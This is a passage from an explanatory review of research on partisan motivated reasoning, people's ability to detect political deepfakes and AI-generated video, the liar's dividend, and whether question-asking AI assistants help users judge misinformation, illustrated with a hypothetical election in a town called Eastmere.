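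In their first study, 1,500 Americans saw real state ballot proposals, including one to introduce ranked-choice voting in Colorado. They also saw politicians' endorsements and a short argument for or against, in random order. Endorsements from a participant's own party raised support by 11.9 points compared with endorsements from the other party, about twice the effect of seeing an argument in favour instead of one against. Participants also thought better of arguments that supported their own views. Seeing the endorsements before the argument did not increase their effect (the estimated difference was −0.8 points, not distinguishable from zero), although many researchers would take the other two results as signs of motivated reasoning.

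The second study removed the parties and had 1,500 people write an argument for a randomly assigned side of each proposal. Among people who learned their side only after reading the information, those assigned to argue for a proposal ended up 7.1 points more favourable to it than those assigned to argue against it. The difference was 4.7 points larger among people who knew their side before reading. Little and Nunnari conclude that arguing may bring on motivated reasoning more than party loyalty does. If so, the Marsh supporter who has spent the evening defending the riot video in a comment thread is at greater risk of motivated reasoning than one who only votes for Marsh.

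The null result in the first study applies only to proposals not identified with either party. The researchers needed real supporters from both parties so they could swap the names, and only these proposals had them. The order test also can't detect a motive that shaped people's priors before the experiment. Little and Nunnari think almost no design could, since a person with such priors responds to new information exactly as someone who acquired the same priors honestly would.

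### Team Spain and Team Greece

In *What Shapes Political Information Processing?*, Merola argues that settling the question cleanly requires manipulating the motive itself. Researchers can't assign people a political party, but they can give them a new loyalty, as Hubeny, Nahon and Gawronski (2026) did in *Understanding Partisan Bias in Judgments of Misinformation*, in two experiments with 1,411 Americans in total.

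*Is Information or Motivation to Blame for Partisan Beliefs?*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an experiment with over 600 people. Participants took a fake personality test that supposedly showed whether they belonged on Team Spain, on Team Greece or on no team, but the researchers assigned them at random. Participants then judged whether statements flattering to one country or the other were true, such as a claim that Spain has produced more Nobel Prize winners than Greece. Because the assignment was random, Team Spain's members knew no more about Spain, on average, than Team Greece's did.

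Team loyalty only a few minutes old was still enough to lower participants' threshold for accepting statements that favoured their own team. Prior knowledge can't explain this, since the groups didn't differ in it, so the result is hard to reconcile with the view that partisan bias is only a matter of different information.

It is less certain that the bias reflected sincere belief. A member of Team Spain who has no idea how many Nobel Prizes either country has won loses nothing by ticking "true" for a claim that favors Spain, so she may just be cheerleading. The fake test may also have changed what people sincerely expected. Someone who thinks well of herself and has just been told that she resembles the Spanish has a reason, though a poor one, to think well of Spain. Both possibilities are speculative, but random assignment to a team doesn't rule out either.

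The larger difficulty is applying results from invented teams to real parties. *Understanding belief in political statements using a model-driven experimental approach*, a study of statements by politicians, found that political fit had a substantial effect, about 0.66, on how readily people believed the statements, and an effect of about 0.08 on how well they told true from false. The Spain and Greece experiments show that motive can produce bias of this kind, but not how much of the 0.66 it produces. Party loyalty probably creates a much stronger motive than Team Spain, because friendships and self-respect can depend on it. But supporters of different parties have also had years of different news, conversation and experience, which the experiments were designed to exclude. And few participants can have had firm beliefs about Spain's Nobel Prizes, so prior beliefs did little to limit wishful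 thinking. The share of party bias due to motive could therefore be larger or smaller than the effect in the experiments would suggest.

There is good evidence that motives contribute to partisan bias, but nobody yet has a reliable figure for how much. Rathje and colleagues' payment experiments can't separate motive from effort and honesty, and Thaler's 9-point estimate comes from a task designed to keep prior beliefs out.

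### What new information should do

The two explanations predict different changes in belief as more evidence arrives. Suppose two more clips of poster-tearing turn up, each as strong as the first and filmed independently of it. (Three copies of one video would count only once.) If the viewers differ only in their priors, the Marsh supporter should now be 99% sure and the Dale supporter 88%, which narrows the gap between them from 50 points to 11. If the Dale supporter is motivated to reject the claim and treats each clip as worthless, he stays at 10%.

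In the model in *Motivated Reasoning and Democratic Accountability* (Little, Schnakenberg and Turner, 2022), motives make voters with different preferences believe different things. They also make all voters respond less to how well a politician has actually performed, which the paper calls desensitisation. If motives have affected only people's priors, enough shared evidence will still bring their beliefs together, but people may disagree for much longer if motives affect how they weigh each new piece of evidence.

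But a viewer who honestly distrusts whoever posted the clips will also barely change his mind. A better test is unwelcome news from a source he trusts. If Dale's own campaign manager admitted to the poster-tearing, a Dale supporter who differed from his neighbour only in his priors and his sources ought to be convinced at once, while a motivated one would start to wonder whether someone had pressured the manager.

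Druckman and McGrath argue that a person who rejects evidence because he doubts its source needs evidence that meets his standards, or a reason to change them. If he rejects it because of its conclusion, better evidence may not be enough, and persuading him would mean dealing with what he stands to lose by accepting it. Hubeny told the Association for Psychological Science that there aren't many effective ways of doing that.

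*Evidence can change partisan minds but less so in hostile contexts*, a survey experiment, found that information changed partisans' views, though less when the political context was hostile. Motivated reasoning would predict this weaker response, because a quarrel between politicians usually has no bearing on whether a particular claim is true. But people may also trust the other side's sources less during a quarrel, in which case a Bayesian would respond less too.

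## What changes when the content is synthetic

Most of the experiments described so far used written headlines, which give people only a claim to judge. A video adds a face, a voice and a setting. If these contain flaws, a careful viewer could notice them, so reflection might protect people better than it does with headlines. But a video that looks and sounds right might persuade people who would have doubted the same claim in print.

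### One scandal as video, audio and text

*Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* (Barari, Lucas and Munger, 2025) compared the same kind of false story in different media. In autumn 2020, the researchers surveyed a representative sample of 5,724 Americans, who scrolled through an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about that year's Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also contained an invented scandal about one of the candidates, Senator Elizabeth Warren. The researchers wrote lines similar to embarrassing remarks that live microphones had picked up from other Democrats, and a professional impersonator performed them. Some participants saw the scandal as a deepfake video, while others heard it as audio or read about it.

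The fake Warren scandal deceived 42% of people who watched it on video, 44% who heard it as audio and 42% who read it as text, according to a Washington University in St. Louis press release, *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*. The video made people think worse of Warren, but not reliably more than the other versions or an ordinary attack ad did. PsyPost's *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* reports that deepfakes made by an undergraduate with publicly available tools may also be no more deceptive than plain text.

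Some of the 42% may not have been fooled by the technology. Nieman Lab, a journalism website, reported that in an earlier version of the paper, 30% of participants leaned towards thinking the scandal was real even when they saw the impersonator perform it as a comedy sketch, with no deepfake. If people believe a video about as often as a headline with the same claim, they are probably judging the claim more than the footage, and research on headlines should apply reasonably well to videos of this kind.

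### Partisans and real footage

In a second task, the same participants watched eight news videos and said which were deepfakes. In the earlier version of the paper, they were right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Their politics mattered mainly for the authentic clips. The first two rows below come from the press release and the third from Nieman Lab's account of the earlier version.

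| Authentic clip | Democrats who accepted it | Republicans who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Barack Obama hinting to Russia's president at a deal after the election | 20% | 50% |
| Donald Trump urging caution about COVID-19 | 58% | 81% |
| Trump getting the name of Apple's chief executive wrong | 87% | 51% |

Lucas attributes these gaps to motivated reasoning, but prior beliefs could produce them too. A Democrat who remembers Trump playing down the virus has an honest reason to suspect a clip of him doing the opposite. Republicans may also have seen the Obama clip more often. Nieman Lab suggests that some participants may have judged whether a clip gave a fair picture of the politician, when the researchers had asked whether it was authentic.

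In the second experiment, Democrats and Republicans were about equally good at spotting the deepfakes, but this doesn't mean partisans judge fakes impartially. In the first experiment, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to believe the Warren scandal. The lack of a gap in the second may reflect the researchers' choice of fakes. It also resembles the results for headlines, where Schwalbe and colleagues found a wider partisan gap for real stories than for false ones.

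Detection depended heavily on what the deepfake showed. Only 21% of participants spotted one in which Hillary Clinton makes an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan, but 89% spotted one in which Trump announces his resignation. Lucas argues that this limits the damage, because the more scandalous a fake is, the fewer people believe it. This is only partly reassuring, because the fake Warren scandal was both damaging and plausible, and it fooled two people in five.

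People who scored high on cognitive reflection were better at detecting deepfakes, as were those who knew more about politics. Digital literacy had the strongest link with detection, which was roughly 25% better for each one-unit increase on the researchers' scale. Short interventions did less. The researchers tried a brief media literacy lesson, accuracy prompts, and telling participants whether they had already seen a deepfake, but these only sometimes weakened the deepfakes' effects, and only somewhat. The comparison slightly favors digital literacy, because the researchers did not assign it at random.

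### What reflective people notice

Appel and Prietzel (2022), in *The detection of political deepfakes*, tried to find out whether reflection helps people detect deepfakes by making them notice bad lip movements or by making them realise that a politician would never say such a thing. In their model, a viewer can recognise a deepfake from its context (such as a news report exposing it), technical glitches or implausible content. People may miss all of these clues unless they stop to think, so the model predicts that reflective people, and people interested in politics, will catch more fakes.

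In the first study, 199 Germans watched a deepfake of Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, endorsing his opponent Jeremy Corbyn. Appel and Prietzel didn't mention fakery when they asked the viewers to write down their thoughts. Eighty-two people (41%) said or suspected that the video was fake. Thirty of them mentioned what Johnson said, 21 mentioned technical flaws and 20 mentioned both. Each extra correct answer on a seven-question cognitive reflection test raised the odds of noticing by 23%. People who were more interested in politics were also more likely to notice.

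In the second study, 233 people were asked directly whether two videos, the Johnson clip and one of Obama, looked technically manipulated. CRT scores predicted detection of the Johnson fake but not the Obama one, and the link was not significant for the two combined. Reflective people were more likely to say the content had made them suspicious, but no more likely to notice glitches (a correlation of .03). This fits Pennycook and Rand's finding that reflective people mostly respond to how plausible a headline is.

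In the third study, 445 people read a fabricated article about the leaked Johnson video, and half of them watched the deepfake first. Watching it made almost no difference to whether they believed the article. On a seven-point scale, they rated its accuracy at 3.13 with the video and 2.98 without it. People with higher CRT scores rated the article slightly less accurate whether or not they had seen the video.

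Appel and Prietzel showed people only fakes, so general suspicion could explain some of these results. They also relied mostly on one video, in which a Conservative prime minister backs the Labour leader. People who reflect on content that strange can easily tell it is fake.

### When trying harder doesn't help

Plausibility is little help in spotting a deepfake when a stranger says something unremarkable. In *Fooled twice*, Köbis, Doležalová and Soraperra (2021) tested this case with 16 nonpolitical ten-second clips of unknown actors. Each of the 210 participants saw eight authentic clips and eight deepfakes, and knew that half were fake. They could replay each clip as often as they liked.

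Participants were right 57.6% of the time (a d′ of 0.48). They called 67.4% of the clips authentic, so they accepted about 75% of the authentic ones and 60% of the fakes. They were also overconfident. Their average estimate of the chance that they were right ranged from 74% to 83%, depending on the clip.

Köbis and colleagues gave some participants a text about the dangers of deepfakes and offered others £3 if they judged a randomly chosen clip correctly. Neither helped, with average scores of 9.1 out of 16 for no intervention, 9.3 for the warning and 9.2 for the money. Payment had reduced the partisan gap in Rathje and colleagues' headline experiments, but here there was no partisan gap to reduce, and participants may have had no more clues to find.

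Köbis and colleagues concluded that people lacked the ability to spot the fakes, not the motivation. That is the most natural reading, but more than three-quarters of participants in every group said they were highly motivated, which left little room for the warning and the payment to make them try harder. The study could also have missed a small improvement, because each group had only about 70 people. But its main result doesn't depend on the interventions. People who were already trying hard did little better than chance, which neither lazy thinking nor motivated reasoning explains.

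### What voices and faces add

People are much better at spotting fakes of politicians they know. Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human Detection of Political Speech Deepfakes across Transcripts, Audio, and Video*, showed 501 people 32 short speeches by Trump and Joe Biden, half of them fabricated. Participants identified 57% correctly from a transcript, 64% from silent video, 81% from audio and 86% from video with sound. The video gave people more chances to catch the fakes rather than making them more believable.

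This seems to conflict with the Warren experiment, in which the form made no difference. One likely reason is that Groh and colleagues told participants to look for fabrications, while those in the Warren experiment were scrolling through a feed. Another is that voice actors supplied the voices for the first set of fakes, and people who have heard Trump speak for years can recognise a bad impression.

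In a second experiment, Groh and colleagues used newer software and replaced some of the actors with synthetic voices trained on the two presidents. Participants caught 83% of the fakes with an actor's voice but only 72% of those with a synthetic one. The synthetic voices removed much of the advantage of hearing the speech. In a third experiment, with 1,006 people and only synthetic voices, accuracy was 58% for transcripts, 65% for audio and 74% for video with sound.

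Reflection helped here too, but not much. In the first experiment, accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points for each of three Cognitive Reflection Test questions a person answered correctly. Half the speeches were real, so general suspicion can't explain this improvement.

Groh and colleagues also showed another 200 people a mixture of real and fabricated speeches and asked what came to mind, without mentioning fakery. Participants voiced suspicion about 32% of the deepfake videos and 6% of the real ones. For audio alone, the figures were 13% and 9%. Some people probably had doubts they didn't write down, but people who were looking for fakes caught 72%, which suggests that inattention matters for video as well. But seeing an obvious deepfake first also made people more suspicious of the real speeches, by 6.3 points. This was nearly as large as the increase for the fabricated ones (7.4 points,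 which could have been chance).

### Newer fakes

All of these fakes altered or imitated recordings of real people, using software from 2023 or earlier. Current tools can generate a whole scene from a written description. *Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested such clips in November 2025. The researchers generated everyday scenes with the video generators Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney and matched them with real footage. The 973 American participants each judged 18 silent clips and were right 62.5% of the time (a d′ of 0.66).

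The participants had no clear tendency to say either "AI" or "real", unlike those in Köbis and colleagues' study four years earlier, who mostly said "authentic". People may have become more suspicious of video since then, though the two studies' clips were too different to be sure. The participants also had a fair idea of their own ability, expecting to get 62% right. But those who were too sure of their individual judgements were more willing to share the clips and more inclined to call them real.

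Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, had 87 people judge 36 clips as real or AI-generated. Participants got 60% right, but their accuracy depended a good deal on how a clip was made. They recognised 79% of the clips that software had animated from a still image but only 43% of those that Veo 3 had generated from text. They took the other 57% for real footage, and judged only slightly more of the actual footage (64%) to be real. They were wrong about real nature scenes about half the time. Sarfraz and colleagues describe a general bias towards assuming clips are synthetic, but their figures imply that participants answered "AI" slightly less than half the time.

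People may not naturally look at the parts of a video that could reveal it is AI-generated. *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026) tracked the eyes of 40 people as they watched 80 videos, half of them AI-generated. Their gaze followed the same patterns for real and generated videos. They put more effort into videos they judged to be real, perhaps because they kept searching for a flaw and didn't find one.

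Average scores don't show a steady decline in people's ability to spot fakes. Participants got 57.6% right in 2021 and 62.5% in late 2025, although the technology had improved greatly. But the studies used different clips, and Köbis and colleagues had drawn theirs from a set that was unusually hard for detection software, so comparisons within a single study are more informative. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a paper on synthetic evidence in court, cites research in which people detected far fewer of the AI images made by more advanced models. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (2026) calls detection a moving target and mentions earlier work in which people judged some AI-generated faces to be human more often than they did real faces.

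### When looking real means little

The weight we should give a realistic appearance depends on its likelihood ratio. The table below shows this ratio, calculated from the studies' results by counting each participant's "authentic" answer as a sign that the clip looked real. Xue and colleagues' shares are approximate.

| Clips | Authentic clips that looked real | Fakes that looked real | Likelihood ratio |
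|---|---|---|---|
| Presidents' speeches, fakes voiced by actors (Groh and colleagues) | 86% | 17% | 5.1 |
| Presidents' speeches, fakes with synthetic voices (Groh and colleagues) | 86% | 28% | 3.1 |
| Strangers talking (Köbis and colleagues) | 75% | 60% | 1.3 |
| Everyday scenes (Xue and colleagues) | 63% | 38% | 1.7 |
| Scenes that Veo 3 generated from text (Sarfraz and colleagues) | 64% | 57% | 1.1 |

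The last row is based on only six generated clips, and none of the figures will hold for every video. But as fakes improve, the ratio should approach 1, and a realistic appearance will then give people no reason to change their minds.

Suppose a video appears in Eastmere in which Marsh promises donors to close the town library. Before watching, a Dale supporter thinks there is a 60% chance that such a video is authentic, and a Marsh supporter thinks 20%. Both then think it looks real. If authentic videos are 5 times as likely as fakes to look real, Bayes' rule takes the two viewers to 88% and 56%, so both conclude it is probably authentic. If fakes are good enough to reduce that ratio to 1.1, the viewers end at 62% and 22%, and still disagree. Better fakes can therefore leave partisans further apart even when nobody reasons badly. If people also want a particular answer, ambiguous footage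 gives them more room to reach it, as Kunda's account predicts.

Because viewers can tell little from how a video looks, they have to rely on Appel and Prietzel's other clues, content and context. Checking the content means asking whether it fits what one already believes. This helps viewers reject the fake Trump resignation but not the fake Clinton tax remark, and it can also lead them to reject authentic footage of surprising events. Context, such as who posted the video and whether anyone else recorded the event, doesn't depend on how good the fake looks.

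People's expectations about how common fakes are can also be badly wrong. In their third experiment, Groh and colleagues made 20% of the speeches fake for some participants and 80% for others, without telling them. The group that saw mostly fakes was slightly less inclined to call any given speech fake, whether it was real or fabricated, which suggests they hadn't noticed how common fakes were. Participants got no feedback, so they had little to learn from, but people scrolling through a feed rarely get any either.

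Visible flaws can still help people spot synthetic media. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) tested deepfakes from 2023. People rated the credibility of an educational talk about viruses at 6.18 out of 7 when the presenter was real and 5.64 when both face and voice were synthetic. The researchers recommend teaching people to look for flaws, but warn that "absence of visible artifacts is not evidence of authenticity". That warning is slightly too strong while many fakes remain crude, but it becomes more accurate as flawless fakes become more common.

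A flaw isn't proof of a fake, either. In another of their experiments, a harmless ghosting effect lowered the credibility of a real video from 6.2 to 5.8. When people watched the unaltered talk, 14% said it had been digitally altered and another 39% didn't know. In Eastmere, the shaky but authentic phone footage of the riot might look more suspicious than the polished synthetic picture of the fire.

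### Calling a real recording fake

If good fakes are common, someone caught on a real recording can claim it is fake. The benefit they get from this is called the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, report that politicians can gain support by falsely claiming that a real scandal is fake. The effect isn't limited to one party. However, the claim was less believable when the scandal was shown on video than when it was reported in writing, which suggests that people still gave video some weight as evidence. The article dates from May 2024, and video's protection against false denials should weaken as people learn how realistic fakes have become.

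Mohamed (2025), in *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes*, studied reactions outside the laboratory by examining comments on X about two recordings from Sudan's civil war. One was a fake, posted in March 2024, in which the army's leader, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, appeared to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. Of the 106 most-liked comments, 82.1% expressed distrust of the post and 9.4% expressed trust.

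Few of the sceptics mentioned AI. It accounted for 10.3% of the reasons Mohamed categorised, compared with 37% for distrust of the person who had posted the recording. Another 16.4% came from people who believed the recording was real but disputed what the post said about it. Some of them defended the orders in the fake recording, which al-Burhan had never given.

The other recording was an authentic leaked conversation in which Mubarak Ardol, a Sudanese politician, took part. In July 2023 he claimed that AI had produced it. Of 105 comments, 91.4% expressed distrust of his claim and only 1.9% expressed belief in it. Many commenters argued that AI could not yet produce overlapping voices, inside jokes and local slang. Others pointed to his reputation.

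Ardol got almost no liar's dividend, at least from the people who wrote the most popular comments. Those comments are a poor sample of public opinion, and the argument that AI couldn't imitate such a conversation would be weaker today. Mohamed sees motivated reasoning in both cases, but honest distrust of the source could explain many of the comments.

### Influence after people know

Recognising a fake doesn't always undo its effect. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes an experiment in which deepfakes made viewers think worse of politicians even when the viewers realised the videos were fake. Fact-checks further reduced belief in the footage but did not repair the politicians' reputations. Media-literacy warnings had almost no effect.

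Appel and Prietzel had found no such damage. Their participants rated Johnson's leadership about the same whether or not they had seen the deepfake. It showed him endorsing a rival, which may be less unpleasant to watch than the extreme shifts in politicians' rhetoric shown in the other experiment. That difference could matter because viewers can associate a politician with an ugly statement even when they know the politician never made it.

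The bad feeling had largely faded by the end of the week. But participants had stopped seeing the videos by then, whereas voters in a real campaign may keep seeing the same clip, sometimes in posts that expose it as fake.

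## Prompting reflection

An assistant that prompts reflection asks the user a question and leaves the answer to them. Accuracy prompts on social media are the simplest version of this, but every user sees the same question. A chatbot can ask about the video someone has sent and follow up on the reply.

The case for asking users questions comes from the inattention account. If people could tell that a story is dubious but haven't tried, a question is enough, and the assistant doesn't need to know the answer. That helps with posts too new for any fact-checker to have looked at. Users may also find it harder to dismiss a conclusion as biased if they reached it themselves. Rossi's *The Maieutic Machine*, an essay on why AI should ask us questions, starts from Socrates, who compared himself to his mother, a midwife. He didn't think he was putting knowledge into anyone's mind, just as a midwife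 doesn't create the child. His questions helped people work out their own ideas.

The comparison to a midwife also suggests a limit to the method. Questions can help people use what they already know, but they can't get an Eastmere voter to name a city she has never seen.

### What to ask

One useful question is what would show the item to be false. *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a chatbot tutor that looks for the weak part of an argument and asks about it. The tutor uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's division of an argument into a claim, the grounds for it, and a warrant, the assumption that connects the two. In the riot post, the claim is that Dale's supporters rioted, the grounds are the footage, and the warrant is that the footage shows Eastmere last night. The warrant is the part that fails,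 though people will probably argue about how violent the footage is. It is therefore better to ask "What ties this to Eastmere?" than "Are you sure?"

Ordinary chatbots may not ask such questions unless someone designs them to. In a pilot study, Shi and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, tutor simulated students who believed a bad argument. In 53% of the conversations the tutor never explicitly challenged the student, and in 60% it repeated the student's points without adding anything. Twenty people who tried the purpose-built tutor rated it above ordinary models, but their ratings of its tutoring don't show that they got better at spotting false stories.

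An assistant can also ask for the user's own judgement before showing any analysis, so that they have to think instead of copying. People may then stick to their first answer, as some of Bago and colleagues' participants seem to have done, so the assistant should probably go on to examine the reasons for it. *Understanding the Effects of AI-Assisted Critical Thinking on Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) describes a system that does this by checking the user's argument for gaps, unreliable parts and contradictions, then asking what would follow if some part of it were different.

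An assistant can also ask whether the user would accept the same evidence if it were about the other side. This is the only one of these questions aimed directly at partisan bias.

Suppose a Marsh supporter sends an assistant the riot video and asks whether it's real. The assistant asks what she thinks, and she says she's fairly sure it is, since anyone can see the bottles flying. It then asks what in the clip shows that it was filmed in Eastmere last night. She watches again and admits that there are no street signs, and that the police are in short sleeves, which is odd for November. The assistant asks whether she would have believed the clip if the caption had blamed Marsh's supporters. She says no, she would have wanted to know who filmed it.

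She now doubts the caption, though the assistant has told her nothing. But she was lucky that the sleeves gave her a clue. If the football match had taken place in winter, she might have found nothing wrong and become more confident in the caption.

### Experiments with assistants that ask

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) asked 204 people to judge whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. Some participants got no help, some got explanations from an AI system that was always right, and the rest got the relevant information from the system as a question. People who got questions were significantly better at recognising flawed reasoning than either of the other groups. According to the project's MIT Media Lab web page, *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, the questions also made people keener to check other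 sources.

Questions beat explanations that were always correct, which is striking because participants given the explanations could have got every answer right by agreeing with them. But the task suited questions unusually well. Participants had to judge whether statements were logically valid, meaning that the conclusion followed from the premises, so they had all the information they needed and didn't have to know whether the premises were true. Some of the gain could also have come from participants being more suspicious, because the improvement was in catching flawed statements.

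Questions did much worse when people had to judge facts. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) gave 98 people 40 claims that could be checked against Wikipedia. Participants answered true or false, then could ask for advice before giving a final answer. The advice came in eight styles. For a claim that Phil Knight had created the sportswear company ASICS, the Socratic advice was to ask how Nike and ASICS were connected. That hint can help someone who knows that Knight co-founded Nike, but not someone who has never heard of him.

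Across all eight styles, advice raised accuracy from 56% to 72%. Socratic questions produced no detectable improvement (p = .57), and people spent about 18 seconds longer on each claim with them than when the advice stated the key fact. Stating the key fact and explaining it step by step helped most. Confidence rose after every style, including those that didn't improve accuracy, so questions may make people more confident without making them more accurate.

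The study is small for comparing styles. The researchers always paired each style with its own five claims, so the claims paired with Socratic questions may have been harder. They also wrote the advice by hand, and they call the work exploratory. But the result fits Danry and colleagues' result if questions help people use what they already know and do little for people who lack a fact.

Questions might still teach people something they can use later. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry et al., 2025) followed 67 people for four weeks. In each of three sessions, participants judged news pictures with headlines, discussed them with a chatbot, and then judged new ones alone. The chatbot was meant to persuade people of the right answer, but it asked guiding questions in only some conversations. For fake items, guiding questions correlated with slightly lower accuracy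 while the chatbot was helping (−.18, not significant) and higher accuracy afterwards (.29).

That pattern fits good teaching, which can slow people down at first. However, the researchers looked at 21 conversational strategies, and the .29 correlation was barely significant (p = .047). The chatbot also didn't choose its strategies at random. Guiding questions correlated more strongly (.46) with how well people did before the chatbot helped them. Rani and colleagues suggest that people had learned from the questions over the weeks, but the chatbot may instead have asked more questions of people who were already good at the task.

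Contrastive explanations offer a middle way between asking and telling. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) tested explanations that compare the AI's reasoning with the answer a person would probably give. Compared with ordinary explanations, they improved people's own decision-making skills without making their decisions less accurate. For the riot video, a fact-checker might explain that the bottles and uniforms are convincing but would look much the same in any city. This tells the user what she missed and gives her a reason to look at the next clip differently.

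### When there is nothing to notice

Many questions about synthetic media direct people's attention to the picture. *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5* (2026), a study of people learning to recognise deepfake faces, lists clues such as background problems, unnatural hair or skin, badly rendered accessories and an overly perfect style. An assistant could ask about any of these clues, but a fake may have none of them, and trying hard didn't much help the participants in Köbis and colleagues' study.

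Asking viewers whether the hair in a picture looks normal could do harm if the picture is a good fake. They may take normal hair as evidence that the picture is authentic, when it is almost no evidence. Questions about context, such as who posted the picture first, are safer, but people usually have to search for the answers.

### Telling people to look it up

*Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2023) found in five experiments that searching online made people more likely to believe false stories. Media literacy guides often tell people to do such searches when they doubt a story.

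In the first experiment, the researchers sent popular news articles to 3,006 Americans within 48 hours of publication. Six professional fact-checkers judged the same articles at the same time. The researchers encouraged a randomly chosen group of participants to search, and this group was 5.7 percentage points more likely than the others to rate a false or misleading article as true, a relative increase of 19%.

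The second experiment asked people to judge an article, then search and judge it again. Of those who had correctly called a false article false or misleading, 17.6% changed their answer to true. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to false or misleading. A third experiment used the same articles three to six months later, after fact-checks had had time to appear, and the effect was about as large (6.6 points). The effect was also about as large for stories about COVID-19, a subject that reliable outlets covered heavily (6.7 points).

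In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded what Google showed people. Searches about false articles led to at least one unreliable news site for 38% of people, compared with 15% for true articles. Belief in false articles rose among people whose results had at least a tenth of their links going to unreliable sites. People who saw only very reliable sites were no more likely to believe a false article than people who hadn't searched.

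Aslett and colleagues explain this with data voids, topics for which a search engine has little reliable material to return. Serious outlets rarely cover a made-up event, while dubious sites copy the story from one another, so someone who looks it up finds apparent confirmation. The results also depend on how the search is worded. One misleading article warned of an "engineered famine". Of the searches that included that phrase, 63% returned an unreliable site, but none of the searches for "famine" without "engineered" did. About 9% of all searches used an article's exact headline or web address. When people did this with a false article, 77% of searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches.

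The link between bad search results and false belief is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't control what Google returned. People with lower digital literacy were more likely to paste the headline into Google, and they may have been easier to convince anyway.

Searching also made people more likely to believe true articles, by 7.2 points in the first experiment and 15 in the fifth. Belief in false articles rose less, by 5.7 and 10.7 points. Searching seems to have lowered people's threshold for believing a story without clearly reducing their ability to tell true stories from false ones. In the three experiments in which people judged each article twice, however, belief in false articles rose more than belief in true ones.

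Not every study agrees. In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube*, 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched for information about them. Their average rating of the content's credibility fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They had rated it low to begin with, though, and people who already doubt a video may search for different things from people who half believe it. Search engines have also changed since Aslett and colleagues ran their last experiment in 2021, as Google has begun putting AI-written summaries above its results.

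An assistant that asks someone to check the riot video should therefore say what to look for. Searching for local news from Eastmere that night is better than searching for the caption, which will mostly find other people who shared it. A real riot would have produced several independent local reports, and anyone can see that there are none.

### Less partisan, or only more careful?

Even a question that gets people to think may not make them less partisan. Extra time to think didn't reduce partisanship in the headline experiments, and Sultan and colleagues found that reflective people were slightly more partisan.

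Giving people unlimited time instead of seven seconds is a weak way to make them reflect, so *Does Reflection Increase Accuracy Rather Than Bias* (2025) reports an experiment with a stronger method. Equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans went through training meant to counter biased thinking. The training didn't reduce their acceptance of fake news, but it made Democrats, though not Republicans, less willing to share it.

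Ludwig and Sommer (2024), in *Mindsets and politically motivated reasoning about fake news*, tried to put people in a balanced frame of mind before they saw any news. Some of their 497 American participants first listed arguments for and against acting on an unresolved personal concern. They then judged 18 political headlines, and were neither more nor less partisan than the other participants. A further analysis found weak evidence that they were more sceptical in general. This was a mild test, because weighing a personal decision, such as whether to change jobs, is very different from judging a headline. Still, it gives no support to the idea that a general habit of balance carries over to politics.

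Overconfidence looks like a more promising target. People often think they are much better at spotting deepfakes than they are, and *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) links overestimating one's own competence to poor decisions about when to rely on AI. A chatbot could respond by asking people how sure they are, but in Rani and colleagues' study, conversations that included such questions were associated with lower accuracy on fakes afterwards (−.42). Rani and colleagues suggest that the questions weaken people's trust in their own judgement, but it is just as possible that the chatbot asked them of people who were already struggling.

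Encouraging intellectual humility may not reduce partisan bias either, since Hubeny and colleagues found no reliable link between the two. A humbler Marsh supporter might still be less critical of posts that favour Marsh.

The best reason to expect a question to reduce partisan bias is a 1984 experiment by the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston. They gave people with strong views on the death penalty studies that supported and opposed it. Telling people to be fair and unbiased did not reduce their bias. The bias largely disappeared when the researchers told them to ask themselves whether they would have judged a study the same way if it had found the opposite. Most people already believe they are being fair, so the second instruction presumably worked because it gave them a specific check to make.

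Recent AI versions of "consider the opposite" have done less well, but they differ from the original method. One of the styles Sabouri and colleagues tested offered competing interpretations. For the claim that the baseball player Ty Cobb was born in Atlanta, Georgia, it gave his birthplace as Narrows, then asked whether Narrows was part of Atlanta and whether he could have been born in the country of Georgia. The improvement in accuracy wasn't significant (p = .064), and participants ranked the style among the worst. In Rani and colleagues' study, playing devil's advocate was associated with much lower accuracy during the conversation (−.56), though the chatbot rarely tried it. Both methods raise extra doubts, including far-fetched ones, whereas the 1984 instruction asked people to apply their own standards evenly. Neither study tested an assistant that gave that instruction.

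### Whom to ask, and when

Eighteen seconds is a reasonable time to spend checking one alarming video, but nobody will spend that long on every post in a feed. Sabouri and colleagues' participants asked for advice in 77% of trials, but they were being paid. One of them got used to the doubtful questions and "eventually stopped reading" them, relying on the factual statement that came first. Others said they wanted an answer without questions. People who use an assistant by choice can switch to one that gives answers, and those least inclined to think will probably switch soonest.

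Prompts to reflect are most likely to help people who know something relevant but haven't used it. An Eastmere resident can compare the riot video with streets she walks down every day, so it is worth asking her what looks familiar, but her cousin abroad has nothing to compare it with. If the picture of the fire has no visible flaws, examining it is unlikely to help either of them, and a question about it should send them to another source.

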